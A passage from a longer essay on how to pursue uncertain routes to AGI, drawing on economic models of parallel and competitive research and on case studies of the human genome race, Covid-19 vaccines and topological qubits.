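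One would expect that pattern if trial and error leads to new mechanisms and theory is more useful for exploiting known ones. But three years later a group at the drug company Novartis extended the count to 2013 and got a very different result. It traced 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based work, 45 small molecules and 33 biologics. Another 33 came from work without a target. Only eight of those came from phenotypic screening in the strict sense of testing large numbers of compounds for an effect. For the other 25, chemists had started from a compound whose effects they already partly knew.

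Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Researchers generally design biologics to hit a known target, so the Novartis group counted all biologics as target-based. Counting them that way in Swinney and Anthony's figures changes the result from 28 to 17 in favour of screening to 42 to 28 against it. The extra five years also matter, because drugs take a long time to develop. All but four of the drugs found without a target originated before 1985, which is about when the tools for target-based work arrived.

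Both groups counted successes but not attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these figures. The Novartis group reported a median time from first idea to approval of 25 years without a target and 20 years with one. These times count against the idea that skipping the theory saves time, though the drugs found without a target were mostly older and were developed with worse tools. The safest conclusion is that people can find new drugs without a theory of the disease if they have a quick test for the effect they want. Cells in a dish provide such a test for some diseases, but nobody has one for general intelligence in a partly built system.

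### Copying what a circuit does

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, takes a position between Kurzweil's and Goertzel's. He argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that builders need to know what the brain's parts do and why that is useful, but can ignore most of the details of how neurons do it.

He expects the "how" to be dreadful. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit of just 37 logic gates on a reconfigurable chip. It did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts, apparently by exploiting stray electrical effects, and it ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Living circuits are no tidier. Crustaceans have a group of thirty-odd neurons that generates rhythms for the gut, and researchers who have had its full wiring for decades still can't completely explain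 how it works. (Byrnes took this example from a book and admits that he hadn't checked the references.)

Yet the circuit's job is simply to make a steady rhythm, which Byrnes points out a programmer can do in one line of code. He argues more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write ordinary software that does the same. He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns, predicting what comes next and choosing actions that bring rewards. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places our instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in another 499, in which case its purpose has no neat explanation.

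This leads Byrnes to the odd conclusion that the principles of human intelligence should be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. Any detail of the worm's neurons could be an accident, or could matter once in five generations, and researchers can't easily tell which. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, which gives builders a target. If he is right, the long failure to emulate the worm is a reason to be pessimistic about copying brains but hardly bears on brain-inspired AGI.

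Byrnes's route still needs some neuroscience. Builders would have to know how the cortex learns, what signals train it and how its regions connect, at least roughly. They would not need to know the details of every spike or the chemistry of every connection. Byrnes doesn't expect better wiring maps to help much with the cortex, because a map of an adult cortex mostly records what one brain has learned rather than how it learned. Maps should be far more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which builders would need to understand to give a machine humanlike social instincts.

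The gut rhythm is a favorable example for Byrnes's principle, though, because everyone can see what a rhythm is. His own description of the cortex includes techniques that "we already understand, and others we don't", and Yudkowsky warned builders against trying to work around that kind of gap in understanding. Byrnes's principle also implies only that an explanation exists, not that anyone will find it soon.

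Unlike Yudkowsky's calculator makers, Byrnes has a way to test guesses. A researcher who thinks she knows part of the cortex's learning method can program it, train a small version and see whether it learns better than the alternatives. In a 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes still thought this kind of approach might be the most plausible route to AGI. In the earlier essay, he guessed that it would take a few decades, which he called a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and acknowledged that plenty of neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks they mean explaining every calculation and how the neurons carry it out. If so, his approach would take less time, but he can't say how much less while nobody knows how many of the cortex's techniques are still undiscovered.

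## Pursuing rival routes at once, and what competition does to the choice

A society that can't tell whether Byrnes, Goertzel or the brain mappers have the right route can pay for all of them. The arrival model supports this, because a design too doubtful for a lone team to start on could still save years as a second project. But every extra team costs money, so a funder has to decide how many routes to back and which ones. Companies that want to win will choose most of the routes, for reasons that differ from society's.

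### Nelson's prototypes

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, criticised the practice of specifying a whole weapon before development began. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued for starting several competing designs and choosing between them later. He thought the case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, couldn't tell which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the cost of the whole system. The paper recommends parallel work if the early stages can substantially reduce the uncertainty.

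*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 it turns out to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one. The averages below are calculated from these figures.

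| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million and saves $12 million on average, because it raises the chance of having a good design from 40 to 64 percent and a good design saves $50 million. The third saves only $7.2 million on average, but three prototypes are still the best choice if each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million. Scherer added the last row because Nelson had left out building prototypes in sequence, which is the cheapest and slowest option.

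Even a poor fighter design in this example produces a fighter, whereas an AGI design can fail to produce an AGI at all. A cheap prototype is also useful only if its performance predicts that of the finished system, which is easier to achieve with trained networks than with a design like Novamente.

### How many routes?

When each route either works or doesn't, the calculation is simple. If a funder already has n independent routes, each with probability p of working, one more raises the chance of success by

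p × (1 − p)^n,

because it matters only if all the others fail. Suppose that success is worth 100 and each route costs 5. The funder should then back four routes if each has a 50 percent chance, and seven if each has a 20 percent chance. At 4 percent even the first route isn't worth its cost. So doubtful routes justify more parallel work, up to the point where they justify none.

Scherer worked through a case like the early search for a drug, in which each test costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If the firm runs all its tests in the first year, it should run 108, which gives a 66 percent chance of at least one success. If it can spread them over two years and stop when something works, it should plan for 174, which raises the chance to 83 percent. The expected wait grows from 1 year to 1.4 years, but profits rise substantially. Allowing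 a third or fourth year adds little more.

In an earlier study, Scherer found that the batches should get bigger as failures accumulate. With a 5 percent chance of success per project and a target of 95 percent overall, the cheapest plan was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects over six periods. Starting small makes even more sense if later teams can learn from earlier failures, whereas teams that help one another as they work are better run at the same time. Nobody could fund 108 routes to AGI, but starting with a few and adding more if they fail doesn't require that many.

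### Routes that fail together

All these calculations assume that the routes succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of two routes works is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both work. For two independent routes with a 30 percent chance each, that is 30 + 30 − 9 = 51 percent. If the two always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30 percent, so the second route adds nothing. If at most one of them can work, the chance is 60 percent.

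A correlation of 0.5 falls in between, at 40.5 percent. An independent second route with only a 15 percent chance of success would give the same total. A funder with one promising route may therefore do better by adding a less promising one that relies on different assumptions.

The arrival model shows the same effect in years. Emulation plus one design with a 20 percent chance of being viable had an expected first arrival of 28.8 years. Adding a second design with the same odds reduces this to 25.2 years if its viability is independent of the first, but only to 27.7 years if both rest on the same idea, so that both are viable or neither is. The second team still helps a little in that case because either team might finish early.

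Nobody can measure the correlation between two ideas that have not been fully tested. Cyc and the Fifth Generation had different teams, machines and goals, but both relied on hand-written logic. Asking which shared assumption, if false, would make both projects fail is probably more useful than counting projects.

### How the Manhattan Project managed its routes

Nelson illustrated parallel research with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Its managers needed material that nobody had produced in quantity, and they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. According to Scherer, the authorities initially backed five ways of making the material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production.

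They could not easily have picked the winner at the start. One of the two methods they rated best in December 1941 proved intractable, and they cancelled its plant in November 1942. Scherer says the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

The project departed from Nelson's advice in one important way when its leaders decided in November 1942 to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production. They lost much of the cheap information that is supposed to make parallel work economical, but accepted the extra cost because they were short of time.

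Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, argues that the managers of the Manhattan Project also combined methods and added new ones during the project, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a race followed by a selection. Two of the production methods together supplied the material for one of the bombs, so neither had to do the whole job. This is encouraging for a funder of AGI research, since a partial brain emulation or half of a cognitive architecture might be useful to a team on another route. But someone has to be able to combine the pieces, and the Manhattan Project had a single management.

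It is also a famous success with an enormous budget, so it can't show how often parallel research is worthwhile. Lenfle notes that RAND researchers found returns fell rapidly beyond three or four parallel attempts. Nelson himself thought that when time is not very important, people should do more background research before they begin development. That advice goes against Goertzel's argument unless an early AGI is worth a good deal more than a late one.

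### When the rivals choose

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) studies two teams that pick their own routes and each want to win. Each team chooses a project, pays for it and gets a result, whose size can represent quality or speed. Society uses only the better result. The team that produced it collects its full value, and the other gets nothing. Both teams are neutral about risk, and the number of teams is fixed at two.

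If the winner's result is worth 10 and the loser's is worth 8, the winner makes society better off by only 2 but collects 10. Its reward exceeds its contribution by 8, the value of the loser's result. A team therefore has too much incentive to beat a strong rival, even though society gains least from such a win.

Dasgupta and Maskin derived three distortions from this, under different assumptions.

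When the two results are independent and a team can pay more to improve its chances across the whole range of results, both teams spend more than is best for society. If the result stands for speed, progress is too fast.

Competition can lead a team to take more risk than is best for society. The results are again independent, but now a team chooses how widely its possible results are spread around a fixed average. Suppose the rival's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and the team can choose that same range or a wider one from 3 to 6. The wider range raises the expected value of the better result from 4.67 to 4.89, so society benefits from some risk. But society gains only 0.22, while the team's own expected winnings rise by 0.28, partly at its rival's expense. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the team will still choose it, leaving society worse off. The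 general result holds only if very good outcomes are not too rare compared with slightly less good ones.

In this version, rival teams choose projects that are too alike. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. A team that moves away from its rival makes it more likely that one of them succeeds when the other fails. Society values that, but the team doesn't count the benefit to its rival. Suppose one team takes the earlier route, which has a 30 percent chance of success. A second team can copy it or try an unrelated route with a 15 percent chance, and the teams split the prize if both succeed. The unrelated route raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 30 to 40.5 percent, while copying leaves it at 30. But the second team copies, because copying gives it an expected 15 percent of the prize and the unrelated route gives it 12.75 percent.

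The assumption that the winner collects the full social value overstates the winner's reward. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that innovations return about twice as much to society as to the innovators. At that ratio, a winner with a result worth 10 collects 5, which is more than the 2 it adds over a rival at 8 but less than the 7 it adds over a rival at 3. So the case that rivals move too fast is much stronger for a close race than for one with a clear leader.

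The result about similarity is more robust. Dasgupta and Maskin found it again in a version where projects either succeed or fail, without assuming that the winner takes everything or that teams are risk-neutral. They still had to assume that a lone success is worth clearly more than a shared one. They thought the result also applied to academics, who compete to be first, and complained that academic projects are "far too similar".

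### Dead ends that rivals hide

Teams in Dasgupta and Maskin's model choose once and learn nothing along the way. Akcigit and Liu instead model two firms that learn as they go. Both firms start on a risky line of research that may be a dead end. A safe line offers a smaller but certain prize to whichever firm finishes it first. Everyone sees a success, but a firm that reaches a dead end can move to the safe line without telling anyone.

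If one planner ran both firms, both would work on the risky line until either got a result, good or bad, then share it and move to the safe line together. Competing firms hide a dead end because disclosing it would bring the rival over to the safe line. The rival then keeps working on a risky line that the first firm already knows has failed.

Secrecy also makes the rival's silence ambiguous. A firm that hears nothing doesn't know whether its rival is still working or has hit a dead end and left. If it has had no result of its own either, its belief that the risky line is good falls from μ to

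μ / (1 + (1 − μ) × λ × t)

after t months, where λ is the rate at which the rival gets results. In an example based on drug development, μ starts at about 17 percent and the stronger firm's λ is 0.065 a month. After 36 months of silence, the weaker firm's belief has fallen to about 6 percent. The prize on the risky line is $1.4 billion, so the expected prize has fallen from over $230 million to about $80 million, close to the $87 million on the safe line. The weaker firm switches at that point. The stronger firm gets results more often, which makes its silence more telling to the weaker firm than the reverse, and it stays until there is news.

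If all dead ends were public, the same 36 months without news would leave the belief at 17 percent, and the weaker firm would have no reason to abandon the risky line. When dead ends can be kept private, the firm quits too early because its rival may already have found one.

In the drug example, the firms put in an average of 14.9 years of work on risky lines per successful drug, compared with 11 years with full sharing. They lose about 12 percent of their possible joint value, nearly all of it because they repeat each other's dead ends. Early switching accounts for little of the firms' loss, but Akcigit and Liu point out that it delays the risky discovery by almost four years, which could matter much more to patients.

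A firm gains from hiding a dead end even if the safe line yields a profit of only $1, because hiding costs it nothing. A small payment can therefore persuade it to disclose. If the profit at stake on the safe line is $10 million, paying the weaker firm $4.7 million or the stronger one $1.8 million to disclose a dead end would recover about $22 million. The weaker firm needs more because disclosure brings a stronger competitor into its next race. Akcigit and Liu don't claim that this scheme is practical, and it works only if a firm can prove that a line is dead. A drug company can show that a compound is toxic, but the builders of a cognitive architecture could hardly prove that no better combination of its parts would work.

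### Too much risk or too little?

Dasgupta and Maskin find that rivals take too much risk, while Akcigit and Liu find that one of them gives up the risky line too soon. The results are compatible because risk means something different in each model. In the first, a risky project has a wide spread of results around the same average, and a team likes that partly because some of its gain comes at its rival's expense. In the second, a risky project may be a dead end, and a team abandons it because it thinks its rival may have discovered this. The team can also switch to a safe line, which Dasgupta and Maskin's teams can't do because they compete for a single prize.

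In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms also do too much risky work. One firm keeps working on a dead end after its rival has left, in the same market where the weaker firm may leave a promising line too early. Disclosure addresses both problems, whereas a funder who simply subsidised risky work might keep the weaker firm on a good line longer but would also pay for more repeated failures.

Comparing Akcigit and Liu's model with Das and Klein's patent race suggests that secrecy makes competition inefficient in more cases. In Das and Klein's race, the firms share the same belief about the innovative method, and competition is inefficient only if one firm is better able to use it. In Akcigit and Liu's model, the weaker firm switches too early even when the two firms are almost equally productive.

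### Crowding into promising fields

Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that when researchers choose between separate problems, too many choose the most attractive ones. In their model, the number of researchers is fixed and innovators receive the full social value of what they find, so the result can't come from patents being too weak.

Their smallest example has two researchers, a good problem worth 3 and a lesser one worth 1. One researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8 in a given period, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. Over one period, putting both researchers on the good problem and giving them one each are both worth 1.5 to society. Over two periods, splitting them is better, at 2.55 against 2.5, because a good problem left unsolved in the first period is still available in the second. Left to choose for themselves, both researchers start on the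 good problem, because each expects 1.25 from it over the two periods and would expect only about 0.9 from starting on the lesser one.

A researcher who joins a crowded problem gets an equal share of its expected value, but part of that share is taken from the people already working on it. Patents don't help, because they reward those who solve a problem but don't direct researchers to the right problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing less attractive lines of research instead. They roughly calculate that society could gain up to 20 percent from a better allocation when researchers never move between problems, and they think the losses from poor allocation could be much larger when researchers do move.

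A "hot" problem in this sense offers each researcher a high expected return, and it may be a small, easy improvement. A prize as large as AGI doesn't by itself mean that too many people will pursue it. Hopenhayn and Squintani mention later work by Lee, who found that a more valuable innovation can attract too few researchers if it is also harder. An unproven design might well attract too few researchers while many work on easier improvements to an existing product. Crowding into hot problems would also be weaker where researchers speed one another up, since the model assumes that two people on a problem are less than twice as likely to solve it as one.

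### When a laggard should gamble

In most of these models, the rivals start level. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, considers a race in which one firm is already behind, and gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, much as sports teams do late in a match.

Suppose a laboratory is 10 points behind and the gap will change by a random, normally distributed amount before the race ends. If the standard deviation of that change is 5 points, the laboratory has a 2 percent chance of overtaking. A riskier method that doubles the standard deviation raises this to 16 percent. Even if the method also sets it back 2 points on average, its chance is still about 12 percent. A laboratory only 1 point behind shouldn't use this method, because its chance would fall from 42 to 38 percent.

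Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, isolate the effect by letting players change only the variance of the race, not the average. Patient players then take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. This is partly because payoffs in the model have upper and lower limits, so a player near the bottom has little left to lose and one near the top has little left to gain. A trailing player has less reason to gamble if second place is also valuable, since it then has more to lose.

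A laggard also has a reason not to copy the leader, because with the same method and the same luck it stays just as far behind. In Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), the laggard therefore picks a different path even though it is less promising, so on average the leader's lead grows. This choice is the opposite of the herding that Dasgupta and Maskin found between equal rivals, and society may benefit from it, because an unrelated route adds more to the chance that somebody succeeds than a similar one would.

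Akcigit and Liu's weaker firm is only an apparent exception to this pattern. It leaves the risky line for the safe one, but it is slower than its rival without having fallen behind, and it can still win a smaller prize on the safe line. A laboratory that trails in a race for one large prize has more reason to gamble than one that can settle for a profitable niche.

### What would count as evidence among AI laboratories

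Each of these effects can also be explained without competition, so seeing that laboratories resemble one another, or that a struggling one has tried something odd, isn't enough to show that competition is the cause.

| Effect | Evidence that would support it | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Routes too alike | Groups with similar budgets and information choose more varied methods when they don't gain by being first | The common method is simply much better |
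| Repeated dead ends | Dated internal records show a laboratory pursuing an idea after a rival had privately dropped it | Its version differed in a way that might have worked |
| Leaving too early | A weaker laboratory drops a method because a rival has gone quiet, without bad results of its own | It ran out of money |
| Gambling from behind | The same laboratory makes more unusual bets when it falls behind and fewer when it leads | It can't afford the leader's method |

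The internal records would be the most useful and the hardest to get. Papers and product launches mostly show successes, while the Akcigit and Liu effect depends on failures and their dates. An auditor with access to several laboratories could compare those dates without publishing the ideas. Researchers who change employers could supply some of this information, though confidentiality agreements might restrict them.

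Testing whether rivals move too fast requires knowing how much later the result would have arrived without the winner. A natural measure is the time until another laboratory matches it. If rivals match most advances within a few months, then by this measure most winners have brought their advances forward by only those months, however large their rewards. The measure understates the winner's contribution, though, because rivals learn something just from hearing that an advance is possible. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor estimating that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one merely from knowing that it was possible.

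## What risky research has yielded in other fields

In June 2000, the two rivals in the race to read the human genome presented their drafts at the White House on the same day. The Human Genome Project was a public effort with an established method, while Celera Genomics was a company whose method critics had expected to fail. Measured by the gap between the two announcements, Celera's gamble saved no time. But the public project had moved its deadline earlier after Celera entered the race, so the gamble may have led the public project to finish its draft sooner.

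### Two ways to read a genome

The human genome is about three billion letters long, and the machines of the 1990s read only a few hundred letters at a time. The public laboratories worked clone by clone. They copied the DNA in large pieces and found where each piece belonged on the chromosomes before breaking it up and reading it.

Weber and Myers (1997), in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*, proposed skipping the large pieces and shredding the whole genome at random. Laboratories would read both ends of each fragment, and a computer would fit the reads together. The paired ends were essential because two reads from one fragment lie a roughly known distance apart and can link the sequence on either side of a gap.

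Random reading leaves holes. If laboratories read c times as many letters as the genome contains, the chance of missing any particular letter is about

e^(−c),

or 0.7 percent when c is 5 and 0.005 percent when c is 10. Weber and Myers wanted 10. In their simulation, the average unbroken stretch grew from 1,000 letters when c was 1 to 226,000 when c was 10, with about 16,000 short gaps left over. They estimated that three years at $130 million a year would pay for the reading and leave $90 million for computing. Clone-by-clone sequencing would cost about $900 million and last until the end of 2003.

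The simulation calculated where random fragments would fall, but it didn't assemble them. It assumed that software could join them wherever they overlapped outside a repeat. Green's *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (1997), the reply published alongside it, disputed this assumption. Long stretches of the genome recur in nearly identical copies, so a read from one copy fits equally well in the others. Green expected the difficulty to grow roughly with the square of the number of repeats. Shotgun sequencing had worked on bacteria, but bacteria have very few repeats and genomes about a thousandth the size.

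He was more worried that a shotgun project would discover a failure late. Teams working clone by clone finish pieces as they go, so they notice errors early. A shotgun team would do nearly all its reading before learning whether the pieces fitted, and if they didn't, "the entire project would have to be junked". He also didn't think a pilot study could settle the matter, since success on one region would be little evidence that the method would work on the whole. Novamente has the same problem, because a failing approach can look like progress until most of the money has been spent.

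Green also thought that the shotgun method would cost more, possibly twice as much or worse. Reading made up about 70 percent of the cost of clone-by-clone work, with c at around 7. Raising c to 10 would bring the cost of reading alone up to

70% × 10/7 = 100%

of the entire clone-by-clone budget, before anyone had filled a gap. Weber and Myers had put their method at less than half the cost of the established one, although they had left out the gap-filling. So informed people looking at the same proposal could disagree about its relative cost by a factor of more than four. That ought to make one nervous about the inputs to the arrival model, which come from people with much less to go on.

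### Celera enters

In May 1998 Craig Venter, who had led the bacterial work, announced a company to try it. According to Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998), he aimed to sequence a large portion of the genome in three years for $300 million. The public programme's managers welcomed the investment but said the result would be closer to a rough draft than to the complete sequence they had promised.

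That autumn they moved their target for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003 and added a goal of a working draft by 2001. The Scientist, in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, presented this as a response to Celera. Francis Collins, who ran the American programme, conceded in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect", but said his side would keep the new date even if Celera gave up. Another public scientist pointed out that the project had already been running two years ahead of schedule. Celera may therefore have brought the finished genome forward by anything from no time at all to about two years, and I doubt anyone can narrow that range much.

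The table's figures for the public project come from NHGRI, the US genome institute that Collins directed. Celera's reading time comes from its own paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001).

| | Public project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Clone by clone | Whole-genome shotgun |
| Draft announced | June 2000 | June 2000 |
| Time spent on the draft | 15 months of large-scale sequencing | 9 months of reading, then assembly |
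| Cost of the draft | About $300 million worldwide | $300 million planned |
| Finished version | 2003, for about $150 million more | None |

It is unfair to compare Celera's $300 million with the $2.7 billion that the United States spent on the Human Genome Project, as people sometimes do. Most of the larger sum went on work other than sequencing the human genome, including new technology and the study of mice, flies and worms, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page. A fair comparison would still add something for the public project's maps, which cost at least tens of millions of dollars, but Celera used those maps too.

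### Did the shotgun method work?

Celera had planned to read each letter of the genome ten times on average and stopped at about five. It made up the difference with the public project's data, which anyone could download. Its programmers cut the public sequence into artificial reads of 550 letters and fed them to the computer along with Celera's own reads.

A year later, three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, objected in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera's artificial reads overlapped perfectly, each by half its length. They tested the effect by cutting simulated reads from the finished sequence of chromosome 22. When perfectly spaced reads covered the chromosome twice, half the sequence lay in stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With the same coverage from randomly placed reads, the equivalent figure was under 2,000. Celera's shredded reads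 could therefore have preserved the way the public project had assembled its sequence. They concluded that Celera's paper provided neither a real test of the shotgun method nor an independent genome sequence.

Celera's scientists replied that chromosome 22 was far too easy. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues repeated the exercise on all the public data, most of which was still rough, and let the computer accept imperfect matches, as it had to with real data. The figure fell to 6,800 letters. They argued that Celera's own paired reads had put the pieces in order, but conceded that neither of their published assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the method. A year later, Adams, Sutton and colleagues (2003) still called the criticism incorrect in *The independence of our genome assemblies*.

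The critics seem right about the 2001 paper, since an experiment that mixes both data sets can't show what one would have produced alone. Better evidence came in 2004, when *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, by Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, described an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 from its own reads, plus about 104,000 pairs of public reads that helped with long-range order. Compared with the finished genome, which was available by then, the assembly reconstructed 92.7 percent of the sequence, and 97 percent of what it contained was in the right order and orientation. Celera's team was evaluating its own work, but it deposited the assemblies in a public database where others could check them.

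After Celera entered the race, Maynard Olson, a geneticist on the public side, predicted that its shotgun assembly would fall into more than 100,000 separate components, too many to place on the chromosomes. Celera's first attempt, which included public data, had 118,968, so the evidence available in early 2001 supported his prediction. Thirteen months after that attempt, a Celera assembly made with better software and without the shredded public sequence had 4,940.

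Green was right that the method would struggle with long, nearly identical repeats, which were involved in about half of the sequence missing from Celera's scaffolds. But he was wrong that they would make the method fail, at least for a draft. By the end of 2002, as Powledge reported in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age*, it had become a conventional way to read genomes, and the public mouse project used it. Waterston and colleagues still expected laboratories to need clones to turn a draft into a finished sequence, and the mouse project was using them for this. Neither method could complete the human genome. According to Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, that took until 2022 and required machines that read tens of thousands of letters or more at once.

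The unproven method was viable, which is encouraging for supporters of Goertzel, but it didn't really get ahead of the conservative route. Weber and Myers had counted on more than 30,000 mapped landmarks that public laboratories had already placed along the chromosomes, and Celera used the public maps, clones and sequence. Under Premise 3, the risky team need not wait for the slow one. Celera did not wait, but only because the slow team had worked for eight years and given its results away.

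### Covid-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, is probably the best recent example of parallel routes. Its leaders backed three vaccine technologies and two developers for each. A protein vaccine contains a piece of the virus, made in a factory. A messenger RNA vaccine contains instructions that the patient's cells use to make that piece. A viral-vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus.

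| Technology | Developers | Record before 2020 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer–BioNTech, Moderna | No licensed vaccine | December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca–Oxford | Very little, mainly Ebola | February 2021 |
| Protein | Novavax, Sanofi–GSK | Decades of use, as in hepatitis B | July 2022 |

Messenger RNA had the weakest record of the Covid-19 vaccine technologies, yet it came first, a year and a half ahead of protein vaccines, which had the strongest. This was partly because developers can change a messenger RNA vaccine by changing its RNA sequence, whereas protein developers have to engineer cells to make the new protein and then purify it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome around 10 January 2020. Moderna and its partners at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled their design three days later and injected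 the first volunteer on 16 March.

Novavax injected its first volunteer in late May, only ten weeks after Moderna. Its large American trial began five months after Moderna's, and its American authorisation came nineteen months after. So most of the delay built up after the design stage, when Novavax, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market, struggled to manufacture consistently at scale. Sanofi and GSK lost months because they had misjudged the amount of protein in their doses. With two developers per technology, it is hard to tell whether a delay was due to a weak method or a firm's bad luck.

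Warp Speed left out the oldest approach, growing the virus and killing it. Sinopharm, a Chinese state company, used that approach, and the United Arab Emirates registered its vaccine on 9 December 2020, two days before American regulators authorised Pfizer's. In trials, Sinopharm's vaccine prevented somewhat under 80 percent of symptomatic cases, against about 95 percent for the messenger RNA vaccines, though the trials differed in place and population. The new technology produced clearly better vaccines, but whether it was faster depends on which conservative route it is compared with.

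Warp Speed's leaders didn't know any of this in advance, and their spending reflects that. They promised up to $3.7 billion to the two protein projects, more than the roughly $2.5 billion Moderna got for development and its first hundred million doses. Pfizer took no development money, only an order worth $1.95 billion, payable on delivery. The United States hardly needed the protein projects in the end, but that doesn't make it a mistake to have funded them as insurance.

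The messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19 were authorised eleven months after the virus's genome was published, but they relied on decades of earlier research. In 1990 researchers first got injected messenger RNA to make protein in living mice. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter its chemistry so that the immune system wouldn't attack it. Other teams spent years developing the fatty particles that carry it into cells and working out how to hold a coronavirus protein in the right shape. Regulators first approved the particles in 2018, for a different kind of RNA drug. In a 2023 study in the *BMJ*, Lalani and colleagues traced $31.9 billion of American public money to the vaccines, of which $337 million funded research before the pandemic and most of the rest bought doses.

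So by January 2020 the prerequisite science for messenger RNA was in place, but no product had been licensed. Two specialist companies, each at least nine years old, had failed to win an approval. Someone who knew the laboratory work would have been much more hopeful than someone who judged by that record, and would have been right. Success still depended on the details of each vaccine. CureVac, a German company older than either, used messenger RNA without the 2005 alteration. Its vaccine prevented only about 48 percent of cases, and the company withdrew it from review in 2021. The unaltered RNA was probably one cause of the low efficacy, and the low dose may have been another.

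### Microsoft's topological qubits

The third contest has no winner yet. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which stray heat or noise easily ruins. Most developers make many poor qubits act as one good one and constantly check for errors. Since 2005 Microsoft has pursued a different idea. It wants to spread a qubit's information between the two ends of a very thin superconducting wire, in states that physicists call Majorana zero modes, so that a disturbance at one spot can't destroy it. If this works, a useful machine would need far fewer qubits for error correction. Microsoft has not published what the effort has cost.

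The states are very hard to identify, because ordinary defects in a wire can produce similar signals. In 2018 a group at Delft that worked with Microsoft reported strong evidence for them in *Nature*. The group retracted the paper in 2021, after outside physicists obtained the full data and found that the paper had left out results that didn't fit.

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip designed to hold eight topological qubits, and said that useful machines were years away, not decades. The accompanying *Nature* paper described only a way of reading out a device, and the journal's editors added to the published reviews that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes. Henry Legg, a physicist at St Andrews, argued that the test Microsoft used to find promising devices could give false positives, which Microsoft rejected. In a preprint that July, Microsoft's team reported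 both of the basic measurements a topological qubit needs. A good qubit needs both kinds of signal to last, but one lasted about 12 milliseconds before it flipped, more than 800 times as long as the other, which lasted about 15 millionths of a second.

Engineers working on superconducting qubits, the most established rival to Microsoft's design, can measure their progress, as steam engineers could. Google reported in December 2024 that when it enlarged a patch of qubits from three by three to five by five, and then to seven by seven, the error rate of the combined qubit roughly halved each time. This doesn't prove that Google will build a useful computer, because an enormous amount of engineering remains. Microsoft entered 2026 still arguing with other physicists about whether its devices contained the Majorana states on which its qubits depend.

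In 2025 DARPA, a US defence research agency, moved Microsoft into the final phase of a programme for testing unconventional quantum designs. DARPA's reviewers can see unpublished data and may know something outsiders don't, so the decision is a reason to raise one's estimate of Microsoft's chances a little. Microsoft has also hedged by working on other companies' trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines, where it has published error-correction results, so it would still have other quantum work if topological qubits failed.

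### Why these stories are a poor sample

Two of these three gambles paid off, but this does not show that two in three risky projects succeed. The genome and vaccine projects are famous because they ended well, and the Wrights' wind tunnel, Newcomen's engine and the Manhattan Project were included in this discussion for the same reason. Suppose that 100 risky projects each have a 5 percent chance of success, and that writers remember every success but only one failure in twenty. They will remember about five successes and five failures, and their readers will think the odds are even.

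A complete list helps. By early 2023 about 180 Covid-19 vaccines had reached human trials, and regulators somewhere had authorised about 50. All six of Warp Speed's candidates eventually got authorisation in at least one country. That is a much better record than one would expect of doubtful designs, so Warp Speed mostly bet on which vaccine would be quickest and best and only partly on whether any would work. It is closer to Nelson's fighter aircraft than to Novamente. (The list is still kind to failures, since some developers gave up only because others had already taken the market.)

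### Grants that tolerate failure

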